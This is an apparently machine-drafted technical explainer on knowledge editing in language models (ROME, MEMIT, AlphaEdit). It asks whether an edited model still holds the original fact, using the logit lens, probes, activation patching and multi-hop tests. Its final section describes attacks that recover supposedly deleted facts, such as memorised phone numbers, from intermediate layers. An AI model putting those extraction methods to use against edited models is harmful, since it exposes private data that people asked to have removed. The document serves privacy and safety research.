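# Original knowledge in the hidden states of language models after weight editing

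## What does a weight edit change, and how can one look inside the model afterwards?

Weight editing, also called model editing or knowledge editing, alters a few matrices in a trained language model so that it gives a new answer to a chosen factual question. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one of them is very expensive, while an edit can take seconds. However, several studies have found that researchers can still read the earlier answer from the edited model's internal computations, or bring it back with a small intervention. An edit may therefore leave the old association in the model and only override it (suppression), while users assume that the old association is gone (replacement).

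*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) illustrates editing with the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle" before the edit and "Paris" after it. Researchers write such a fact as a triple (s, r, o), with a subject s (Space Needle), a relation r (located in the city of) and an object o (Seattle). The edit aims to replace the old answer, o, with a new answer, o* (Paris), giving the triple (s, r, o*).

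### How a model recalls a fact

A language model of the transformer type splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was there before:

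hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the token's hidden state after layer l, aˡ the output of the attention block and mˡ the output of the MLP. After the last layer, L, the hidden state is the token's initial vector plus everything that the blocks have added on the way, a sum that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, wrote out as

hᴸ = h⁰ + Σ aˡ + Σ mˡ

This running sum is the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it, and a block can remove something only by adding a vector that cancels it. The model multiplies the final hidden state of the prompt's last token by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

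Two positions in the prompt matter most for facts. The last subject token is the final piece of the subject's name. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so here it is "le". The last token is the end of the prompt, "of", where the model predicts the answer. Meng and colleagues found the importance of the last subject token with an experiment they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, then added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one hidden state to its clean value. Restoring the last subject token's state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. The MLPs accounted for most of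 the effect at this position, and attention mattered more at the last token.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces the stages of factual recall in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In the early layers, the MLPs add various attributes of the subject to the hidden state of its last token. The hidden state for "Iron Man", converted into a ranked list of tokens, included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens in the upper layers were words found in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88 per cent, while switching off the corresponding attention blocks cut it by less than 30 per cent.

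Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the last token. In the upper layers, attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention block) carry the attribute that fits the relation from the last subject token to the last token. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in these layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. In 68.2 per cent of the queries to GPT-2, at least one attention block added to the last token a vector whose top-ranked word was the model's final answer. MLPs did so in 31.3 per cent.

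Geva and colleagues found that even in an unedited model, the answer's average rank at the last subject token was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000, measured at the layers where attention extracted it. A low rank for "Seattle" at that position after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed anything. The MLPs also do not hold all the knowledge. For 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2, an attention head's own weights mapped the subject to the answer. Causal tracing typically points to the last subject token, but for the prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it pointed to "Mitsubishi".

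### How ROME writes the new fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues built on causal tracing, changes one matrix in one MLP, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. In an MLP, a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming hidden state into a long vector k, the key. A second matrix, W, turns the key into the MLP's output Wk, the value. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a stored value for each key, and changes W so that the key for the Space Needle returns a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

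The method first computes a key, k*, for the subject. It runs the model on a small set of texts that begin with random words and end in "Space Needle", then averages the keys at the last subject token. A token in a GPT model receives information only from the tokens before it, so k* depends on the subject and whatever precedes it, but not on the relation, which comes later in the prompt. A sentence about the tower's height therefore produces nearly the same key as a sentence about its city.

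Next comes the value. With all weights fixed, gradient descent searches for a vector z that makes the model answer "Paris" when z takes the place of the MLP's output at the last subject token. The search minimises

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z[o* | xⱼ + p] + D_KL(P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′])

where

- P_z stands for the model's probabilities with z in place, and P for its ordinary probabilities;
- p is the factual prompt, and x₁ to x_N are random texts put in front of it;
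- p′ is the neutral prompt "Space Needle is a";
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second keeps the model's general description of the subject stable, so that the model does not start describing the Space Needle as a university, for example. Neither term includes the old answer, "Seattle", which becomes less probable because "Paris" becomes more probable. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and the resulting vector is v*.

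The last step stores the pair (k*, v*) in the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of everything already stored. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys recorded as the model processed Wikipedia text. Λ is a column vector. It is the difference between the wanted value v* and the value W returned for k*, divided by a number that makes W′ times k* exactly equal to v*. The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row, and a column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Among all matrices that map k* to v*, W′ changes the values of the stored keys least, in the least-squares sense. The factor C⁻¹ achieves this by steering the change away from directions that many keys share.

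The vector that the update adds to the MLP's output for a given key is the edit write. For any key k it is

(W′ − W)k = [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*] · (v* − Wk*)

The fraction in square brackets is a number that equals 1 when k is k* and should be close to 0 when k is the key of an unrelated subject. A ROME edit therefore always writes along one direction, with a strength that depends on how much k resembles the key for the Space Needle. The edit leaves every other matrix in the model unchanged.

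### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several MLPs, those of layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact it first finds a target hidden state for the last subject token after the highest of these layers. It then goes up layer by layer and makes each MLP contribute a roughly equal part of the difference between the target and the present state. The update in each layer is

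Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, R holds what their present values still lack, and C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C. A larger weight protects the stored associations better and fits the new ones less exactly. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in this way, and the model then gave the new answer in 96.7 per cent of cases. With ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, the figure was 21.0 per cent.

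Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricted the update Δ to protect existing facts. They collected the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and computed a projection matrix P for which PK₀ is zero or nearly zero. Applying ΔP in place of Δ gives (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the values of the protected keys do not change. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 98.9 per cent of the edits succeeded on the CounterFact test set, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained the same success rates with the original models. They also found that the advantage was less consistent in newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, and that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

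### What the usual scores measure

Most of the evidence on editing comes from two test sets, CounterFact and zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues compiled alongside ROME, has 21,919 records. Each record has a false fact to insert, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, along with two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as other sights in Seattle. zsRE is an older set of questions that editing researchers use to insert correct facts. Each record has one paraphrase and one unrelated question.

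Researchers report three main scores on both zsRE and CounterFact. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit, and generalisation is success on paraphrases of it. Locality, often called specificity, is the share of prompts about other subjects that the model still answers as it should. An edit counts as successful on zsRE if the new answer is the model's top prediction, whereas on CounterFact the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0 for efficacy, 96.4 for generalisation and 75.4 for locality. The unedited model scored 22.2, 24.7 and 78.1, so it already gave the "new" answer a higher probability than the old one in about a fifth of the records.

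All these scores measure only the model's outputs. An edit would pass the CounterFact efficacy test even if "Seattle" remained almost as probable as "Paris". In practice, ROME edits to GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable than the old one by 97.9 percentage points on average. But even after such an edit, the layers below the output could contain a strong trace of "Seattle", and finding it takes other tools.

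### The logit lens, probes and activation patching

The simplest tool, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and passes it through the model's own output matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derived it from the residual stream. The model's real output scores are

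LayerNorm(hˡ + all later updates) · W_U

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step and W_U is the output matrix. Setting the later updates to zero leaves

LogitLens(hˡ) = LayerNorm(hˡ) · W_U

A softmax then gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every layer and token. One would run the Space Needle prompt on the edited model and record the rank or probability of "Seattle" and "Paris" after each layer, at both the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. If a name has several tokens, this method generally tracks only the first, such as "Wash" for Washington.

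The logit lens needs no training, and anyone with the weights can apply it. But it finds information only in a form that the output matrix can decode, and it gives poor readings on some model families. To address this, Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens, which passes the hidden state through a linear map learned for that layer, adds a constant, and then applies the output matrix.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, and it can pick up information along any direction in them. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this approach and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict an athlete's sport (basketball, baseball or football) from the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.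 They concluded that the MLPs were looking up the fact where the probes' accuracy rose steeply from one layer to the next. Such a probe needs many examples that share a small set of answers, so Guo and colleagues could not train one on CounterFact, whose answers do not fall into a few categories. For the Space Needle, one would train a probe to predict the city of many other landmarks and then apply it to the edited model's hidden state for "le". A correct prediction would show that the information is present in linear form, but not whether the model uses it.

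Activation patching can answer that further question because it changes the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the model on the first and saves its hidden states. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing one hidden state with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied state contained information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

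Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can supply the answer, because disrupting one leaves the output almost unchanged, so each looks unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching detects only what differs between the chosen prompts, and that its results hold only for prompts of that kind.

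The edited and unedited models have the same shape, so one can also copy states between them. Suppose one copies the unedited model's state for "le" at some layer above the edit into the edited model. If the answer goes back to "Seattle", the later layers can still turn such a state into the old answer. The experiment would not show that the edited model has any such state of its own.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for non-experts, where reading a hidden state and patching it give different results. For the layer 20 hidden state of the token "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. But copying that state into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

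### Readable, used, recoverable

The statement that the old answer "is still in the model" can mean several things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The old answer is readable if one can decode it from hidden states during an ordinary run of the edited model. It would be readable, for example, if a logit lens ranked "Seattle" highly at some layer or if a probe still placed the Space Needle in Seattle.

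The model uses the information decoded from its hidden states if altering that information changes the output. One could test this by removing the direction that decodes as the old answer, "Seattle", from the hidden states and checking whether the probability of the new answer, "Paris", changes. If it rises, the trace of the old answer was still lowering the probability of the new one. If it doesn't change, later blocks may not depend on the trace, though a second copy elsewhere could produce the same result.

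The old answer is recoverable if a change to the input or the weights makes the edited model give it again. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put the Wikipedia summary of the old answer in front of the prompt whose answer had been edited. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model edited with AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 100 per cent on their test cases, but with the added text it returned to the old answer in 72.5 per cent of them. They had selected the cases for this kind of failure, so the figure is not a rate for edits in general.

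None of these properties guarantees the others. In the same experiments, with models edited by ROME and MEMIT, Xie and colleagues found that the old answer ranked behind the new one at the last subject token throughout the earlier layers. Attention heads in later layers then brought the old answer back. Applying the logit lens only to the last subject token would have shown little sign of the old answer, even though it was recoverable.

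Recoverability also depends on what information the intervention supplies. A summary of Seattle contains the word "Seattle", and further training on the sentence "The Space Needle is in Seattle" might teach the fact again. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining edited models on half of the edited facts and testing them on the other half, so any old answers that returned in the second half could not have come from the retraining examples.

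## What does an edit leave untouched by construction?

Some traces of the old answer survive every ROME edit because of how the method changes the weights. We can list these traces from the formula before running any experiment, so we learn nothing new by finding them in an edited model.

### Hidden states below the edit

A transformer computes its layers in order, and ROME changes one matrix in one layer. In GPT-2 XL this is layer 17, counting from 0. For any prompt, the edit therefore doesn't change any token's hidden states after layers 0 to 16. MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, so the hidden states after layers 0 to 2 stay the same.

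The unchanged states can contribute strongly to the old answer. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the state of the last subject token had its strongest average effect at layer 15, two layers below the edit. Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing while holding the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. The lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher layers kept most of theirs. Early states may thus mainly identify the subject, while later MLPs supply the facts about it, so the strong effect at layer 15 does not show that the state there already encodes "Seattle".

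### How far the edit write reaches

At the edited layer, each token's key is also unchanged, because it depends only on lower hidden states and on weights that ROME leaves alone. Only the MLP's output differs, and it differs by the edit write. Let c stand for the strength of the write, the fraction in its formula, which is 1 for k* and close to 0 for the keys of unrelated subjects. The output for any key k is then

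W′k = Wk + c · (v* − Wk*)

For a key with c = 0.3, the MLP returns its original output plus 30 per cent of the full edit write. If c = 0, the output is unchanged.

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this linearity that editing adds a new value to the stored knowledge rather than replacing it. This is true of the matrix, but it does not establish what v* contains. At k* itself, the MLP's old output Wk* survives only to the extent that v* includes it. There is some reason to expect that it does. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT, finds the new value by searching for a vector δ to add to the original value v, so that v* = v + δ. Whatever v contributed to the old answer therefore remains in v* unless δ cancels it.

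In practice, c falls quickly as the wording changes. Yan and colleagues measured it in LLaMA-2 on 100 CounterFact samples:

- When they rephrased the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", c generally dropped from 1 to below 0.4, in some cases to the level of a random key.
- When they put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt, c ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

Querying in a different language from the edit weakens the write further. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, computed c for edits made to Llama-3.1-8B in English and queried in other languages. For German, c peaked at about 0.4, near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 at every layer. Edit success fell in a similar order. With AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0 per cent of cases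 in English, 89.6 per cent in German, 58.7 per cent in Hindi and 54.1 per cent in Urdu. The weak write only partly explains this drop, because Verma and colleagues also found that the change needed in the other language pointed largely in a different direction from the English write. Even a full-strength write would have missed much of it.

When MEMIT inserts many facts together, a query receives a weighted sum of all their writes. For Hindi and Urdu, the combined weights on the wrong facts were 8 to 20 times as large as those on the right ones, compared with 4 to 5 times for German.

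However, the edit applies to the subject's other relations at almost full strength, because the key barely depends on the relation. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters (2025)* confirmed this for MEMIT on GPT-J. The keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and editing the second fact often spoiled the edit of the first.

### Blocks above the edit

The MLPs and attention heads after the edit keep all their weights, but their input changes because they read from the residual stream, which now includes what the edit adds at the last subject token.

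The edit write affects later attention heads and MLPs differently. An attention head applies a linear map to the states it reads, apart from a rescaling. If it attends to the same tokens as before, its output is roughly the same as before, plus its map of the edit write. This matters for the facts that Geva and colleagues traced to the heads' own weights. An MLP is nonlinear, so the edit write can switch some of its neurons on or off, and the MLP's old contribution may shrink, grow or disappear. A later MLP may therefore no longer add anything in favour of "Seattle", even though its weights are unchanged.

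### No term against the old answer

ROME's loss rewards the new answer, through the term −log p(o*), and has no term for the old one. It does not follow that the search for v* leaves the old answer alone. Let s be an answer's final score and p its probability after the softmax. The derivatives of −log p(o*) with respect to the scores of the new and the old answer are

∂L/∂s(o*) = p(o*) − 1 and ∂L/∂s(o) = p(o)

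Gradient descent moves against these derivatives, so it pushes the score of "Paris" up and that of "Seattle" down. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 60 per cent for "Seattle" and 1 per cent for "Paris". The upward push on "Paris" is then 0.99 and the downward push on "Seattle" is 0.60. Once "Paris" reaches 95 per cent, all other answers share the remaining 5 per cent, so the push on "Seattle" is at most 0.05. The search can stop there, with "Seattle" still well ahead of every other wrong answer.

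The editing objective also constrains only the final scores. A hidden state in the middle of the model can still favour "Seattle" as long as later layers raise the score of "Paris" enough. Newer methods have kept this design. *DOW-KE (2026)*, which optimises the updates of several layers jointly, also combines the negative log-likelihood of the new answer with a divergence term on general prompts about the subject.

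### A toy example

A small calculation shows how an edit can succeed on its own prompt and fail nearby. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of the support it gets from different layers. Layers that the edit does not affect give the old answer a support of 1. The edited layer gives it 2c, since a query whose key differs from k* retrieves less of the stored value. The edit write gives the new answer 4c. The totals are

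old answer: 1 + 2c  
new answer: 4c

If the edit's write also cancels the old value at the edited layer, the old answer has a support of 1 at every c, while the new answer still has 4c.

| c | New answer | Old answer if the write only adds | Old answer if the write also cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Both edits pass the efficacy test, which uses the edited prompt, where c is 1. With the edit that only adds, the old and new answers tie at c = 0.5, and at c = 0.3 the old answer leads by 1.6 to 1.2. With the edit that also cancels, they don't tie until c falls to 0.25. These numbers are arbitrary, but rephrasing the subject in LLaMA-2 can easily bring c into the range between the two ties, where the edits give different answers.

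But better robustness does not prove cancellation. Suppose a stronger write gives the new answer 6c and cancels nothing. Its lead is 6c − (1 + 2c) = 4c − 1, the same as the cancelling edit's lead at every value of c. Comparing the old and new answers therefore cannot distinguish the two edits, however many prompts are used. Distinguishing them requires measuring the old answer's own support, either inside the model or relative to a third answer.

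Yan and colleagues derived a similar condition for real models, under the simplifying assumption that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer. The write, scaled by the similarity between the query's key and k*, must be large enough to overcome the old answer's initial lead. A method can make up for low similarity with a larger write, but Yan and colleagues warn that large writes may damage the model in other ways.

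### Editing where the fact does not seem to be

If the edited layer were the model's only source for the fact, the constant 1 in the toy example would be 0, and the new answer would lead at every c above 0. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the edited layer is often not the only source. They used causal tracing on each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly to see which layers' MLP outputs carried the information. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

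For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet the edits still worked. The average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, though they should have been if edits worked best where the fact resides. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

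Almost all the scores were close to the maximum, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But the result was similar for paraphrases, where scores varied more. The layer alone explained 27.9 per cent of the variance in those scores, and the layer and tracing together explained 30.3 per cent. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by directly minimising the probability of the old answer. Tracing was no better at predicting where this would succeed.

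Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Later work supports the separation between where a fact appears and where to edit it, though not uniformly. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them (2026)* reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* examined models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across groups of layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. These correlations compare layer averages, so even the high one does not contradict Hase and colleagues'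 finding about individual facts.

A successful edit at layer 6 leaves every weight in layers 16 to 20 unchanged, even for a fact whose causal tracing effect peaks in those layers. Many edited models therefore probably retain the means of producing the old answer. This does not establish that they still produce it internally, because causal tracing locates informative hidden states, not the weights that store a fact, and the MLPs at layers 16 to 20 receive a different input after the edit.

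### Two-hop questions and the deeper layers

More direct evidence comes from questions that depend on the edited fact but don't name its subject. Zhang and colleagues describe an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

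They first studied how an unedited GPT-J handles such two-hop questions. They applied the logit lens to the last token and tracked the intermediate subject, here Spain, and the final answer across layers. Spain peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer at layers 21 to 24. When the question named Spain directly, the subject showed no such peak at the last token.

To test whether the intermediate subject mattered, they changed the last token's hidden state just enough to make the lens scores for "Spain" the lowest in the vocabulary. This lowered the probability of the final answer most clearly at layers 17 to 19, while doing the same for an unrelated word had no significant effect. A similar intervention on the MLP outputs had its effect at layers 17 to 21, but they measured this by applying the lens to the same MLP's output, not in the model's final answer, so it is weaker evidence of what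 these MLPs contribute.

They then edited GPT-J with PMET at layers 3 to 8 and tested it on two sets of roughly 300 two-hop questions. When the edited fact was the first hop, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", the model answered 64.3 per cent correctly. When it was the second hop, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", the model answered only 2.9 per cent correctly. With incomplete sentences as prompts instead of questions, the figures were 43.4 and 4.6 per cent. An inability to chain facts cannot explain the gap, because before the edit the model had given the correct old answer to 41.7 per cent of the questions in the second-hop set.

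The formula for the edit write explains much of this failure. The word "Spain" does not appear in the Barcelona prompt, and a representation of Spain emerges at the last token only around layer 15, well above the edited matrices at layers 3 to 8. Those matrices therefore never receive a key close to the one for Spain, so c stays low and the model computes almost what it computed before.

Zhang and colleagues found that the old answer persisted after editing when the edited facts came at the end of the chain. On such questions in the larger MQuAKE-3K test set, which has questions of two to four hops, the unedited model gave the old answer 44.3 per cent of the time, and the PMET-edited model still gave it 41.9 per cent of the time.

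Their own method, IFMET, adds another edit at layers 16 to 20, using two-hop prompts and taking the key from the last token. For the same questions, it reduced the share of old answers to 24.3 per cent and raised that of correct new answers from 6.5 to 33.4 per cent. Both the layers and the prompts mattered. On a smaller test set, PMET scored 15.9 per cent on multi-hop questions and IFMET 28.4 per cent. Using the two-hop prompts on the shallow layers gave 15.1 per cent, and using ordinary prompts on the deep layers gave 17.7 per cent. With IFMET, however, specificity fell from 78.6 to 69.9 per cent. Results for LLaMA-2-7B were similar.

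Zhang and colleagues conclude that the deeper MLPs hold an unedited copy of the old fact. The persistence of "Madrid" shows that some unedited route to the old answer exists, and their interventions suggest that it runs through the middle and upper layers. The success of the deep edit is weaker evidence for a stored copy, because Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can work at a layer whether or not the fact is stored there. In some cases the model may also have learned to link Barcelona to Madrid without going through Spain.

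*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on depth with ROME in GPT-J. When the edited fact was the second hop, accuracy rose from 3.9 per cent for an edit at layer 5 to 10.0 per cent at layer 20. When it was the first hop, accuracy fell from 28.3 to 3.3 per cent. Deep edits also generalised poorly. The average cosine similarity between a subject's keys in the original and a rephrased prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, which makes the edit less reliable.

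Writing the same fact into six layers between layers 5 and 20 raised second-hop accuracy to 39.8 per cent. But specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, so the repeated writes also overrode the answers for neighbouring subjects.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) refined the approach in *ACE* by choosing which layers to edit based on the contributions of individual neurons. They edit both the layers whose neurons supply information about the answer and the layers whose neurons activate those neurons earlier in the model. Their method improved on PMET's multi-hop accuracy by 9.4 per cent in GPT-J and 37.5 per cent in the newer Qwen3-8B. Leaving the answer-supplying layers out of the edit caused a drop of 40.5 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for the activating layers.

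### Which kinds of survival need evidence

The table sorts possible findings about a ROME-edited model by how much the construction of the edit already settles.

| Finding | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer is readable below the edited layer, as it was before | Certain | The hidden states are identical |
| Subtracting the update brings back the old answer | Certain | This restores the original weights |
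| Copying all tokens' hidden states from the unedited model, just above the edit, brings back the old answer | Certain | All later weights are the same |
| The old answer persists on prompts that never produce a key close to k* | Expected | The edit write is close to zero |
| The old answer is readable above the edit on the edited prompt | Needs evidence | v* may cancel the old value, and later blocks read a changed input |
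| The edited model uses the remaining trace | Needs evidence | Later blocks may ignore it |
| The old answer returns on the edited prompt after an intervention that does not supply it | Needs evidence | No old association may be left for the intervention to bring out |

Copying only the last subject token's state is a borderline case because the result is predictable only at some layers. Just above the edit, the other tokens carry only weak edit writes, so the old answer should nearly always return. Several layers higher, attention may already have carried information from the edited state to later tokens, so the old answer may not return. Adding a prefix to the input may also bring back the old answer simply by changing the subject's key and lowering c, so one has to measure the edit write with the prefix in place.

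Even in layers above the edit, a trace of the old answer is evidence of the original knowledge only when compared with a baseline. He et al. found the old answer among the ten most probable tokens in 46 per cent of cases after a ROME edit, and took this as a sign that the edit adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the original. But a prompt that asks for a city makes many cities probable, so "Seattle" would have to rank above comparable cities with no connection to the Space Needle. A probe needs a further check, because the edited model's hidden states still identify the Space Needle. If the probe has learned which city goes with which landmark, it could output "Seattle" from the landmark's identity alone, even if no later layer of the edited model made that connection.

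## Does the logit lens still show the old answer after an edit?

The search for old answers inside edited models began with a concern about privacy. A language model may have memorised someone's phone number. Developers usually respond by training the model not to reveal it, but the number can remain in the weights, where anyone who downloads the model can look for it. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) argued that developers should delete such information from the weights, and tested whether weight editing does this. They attacked edited models in three ways, two of which use the logit lens.

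### Twenty candidates for a deleted fact

In their threat model, an attacker extracts up to B candidate answers from the edited model and succeeds if the old answer is anywhere among them. B is the attack budget. A list can be enough to do harm, because the attacker may be able to try each candidate like a password, or to harass someone at several possible email addresses at once. Someone who asked a company to delete a work address would also hardly be satisfied if the model still produced ten addresses with the right one among them. For N facts, the success rate is

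AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

where yᵢ is the old answer to question i, Cᵢ is the list of candidates, and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The Head Projection attack fills the list from the logit lens. Let Dˡ be the lens's probability distribution at the last token after layer l. The attack takes the k most probable tokens at each layer in a chosen set L:

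C = ⋃ top-k(Dˡ), over all l in L

The budget is k times the number of layers, so taking four tokens from each of five layers gives at most 20 candidates. Patil and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", after an edit that stops the model from answering "Spain". At one intermediate layer, the four most probable tokens are Downtown, Dublin, Switzerland and Spain.

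The Probability Delta attack looks at changes between layers. An answer that is prominent in the middle of the model and absent from the output must gain probability at some point and lose it later. The attack therefore collects the tokens that rise or fall most from one layer to the next:

C = ⋃ [top-k(Dˡ⁺¹ − Dˡ) ∪ bottom-k(Dˡ⁺¹ − Dˡ)], over all l in L

The third attack needs no access to hidden states. It rephrases the prompt and samples answers from the edited model.

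Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J one fact at a time, with ROME at layer 6 or MEMIT at layers 5 to 7, and ran further tests on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They kept only facts that the unedited model knew and that had single-token answers. For GPT-J, this left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. According to the published version (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2024), the unedited model also had to give the correct answer a probability of at least 2 per cent.

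The main experiment used ROME to make GPT-J output the meaningless word "dummy" in place of the CounterFact answer. With a budget of 20 candidate answers, the Probability Delta attack recovered the old answer for 38 per cent of the facts, Head Projection for 37 per cent and rephrasing for 29 per cent. With a single candidate, Probability Delta recovered it for 18 per cent. Raising the budget above 20 increased success only slightly.

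The Head Projection rate rose to 55 per cent when the edit's target was "I don't know" instead of "dummy". The rate also varied with the editing method, reaching 67 per cent on CounterFact and 89 per cent on zsRE with MEMIT and "dummy". Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an update over several layers, as MEMIT does, may make a model more vulnerable, or that MEMIT's edits may just have been weaker. MEMIT's rewrite score on CounterFact was 87.5, compared with 99.6 for ROME, which gives the second explanation some support.

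### Which layers they read

An attacker can choose which layers to inspect. On a separate set of 100 facts, Patil and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the 20 candidates among layers and kept the most successful. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Head Projection worked best with the top four tokens at each of layers 17 to 21. Probability Delta worked best with two tokens at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23).

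In all three models, the old answer was easiest to find in the upper part of the network, some layers before the output. The best layers for Head Projection were 41 to 45 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and 23 to 27 of 32 in Llama-2. All these layers lie above the edited ones, where the edit could have changed what the lens shows, so finding the old answer there doesn't simply follow from how edits work.

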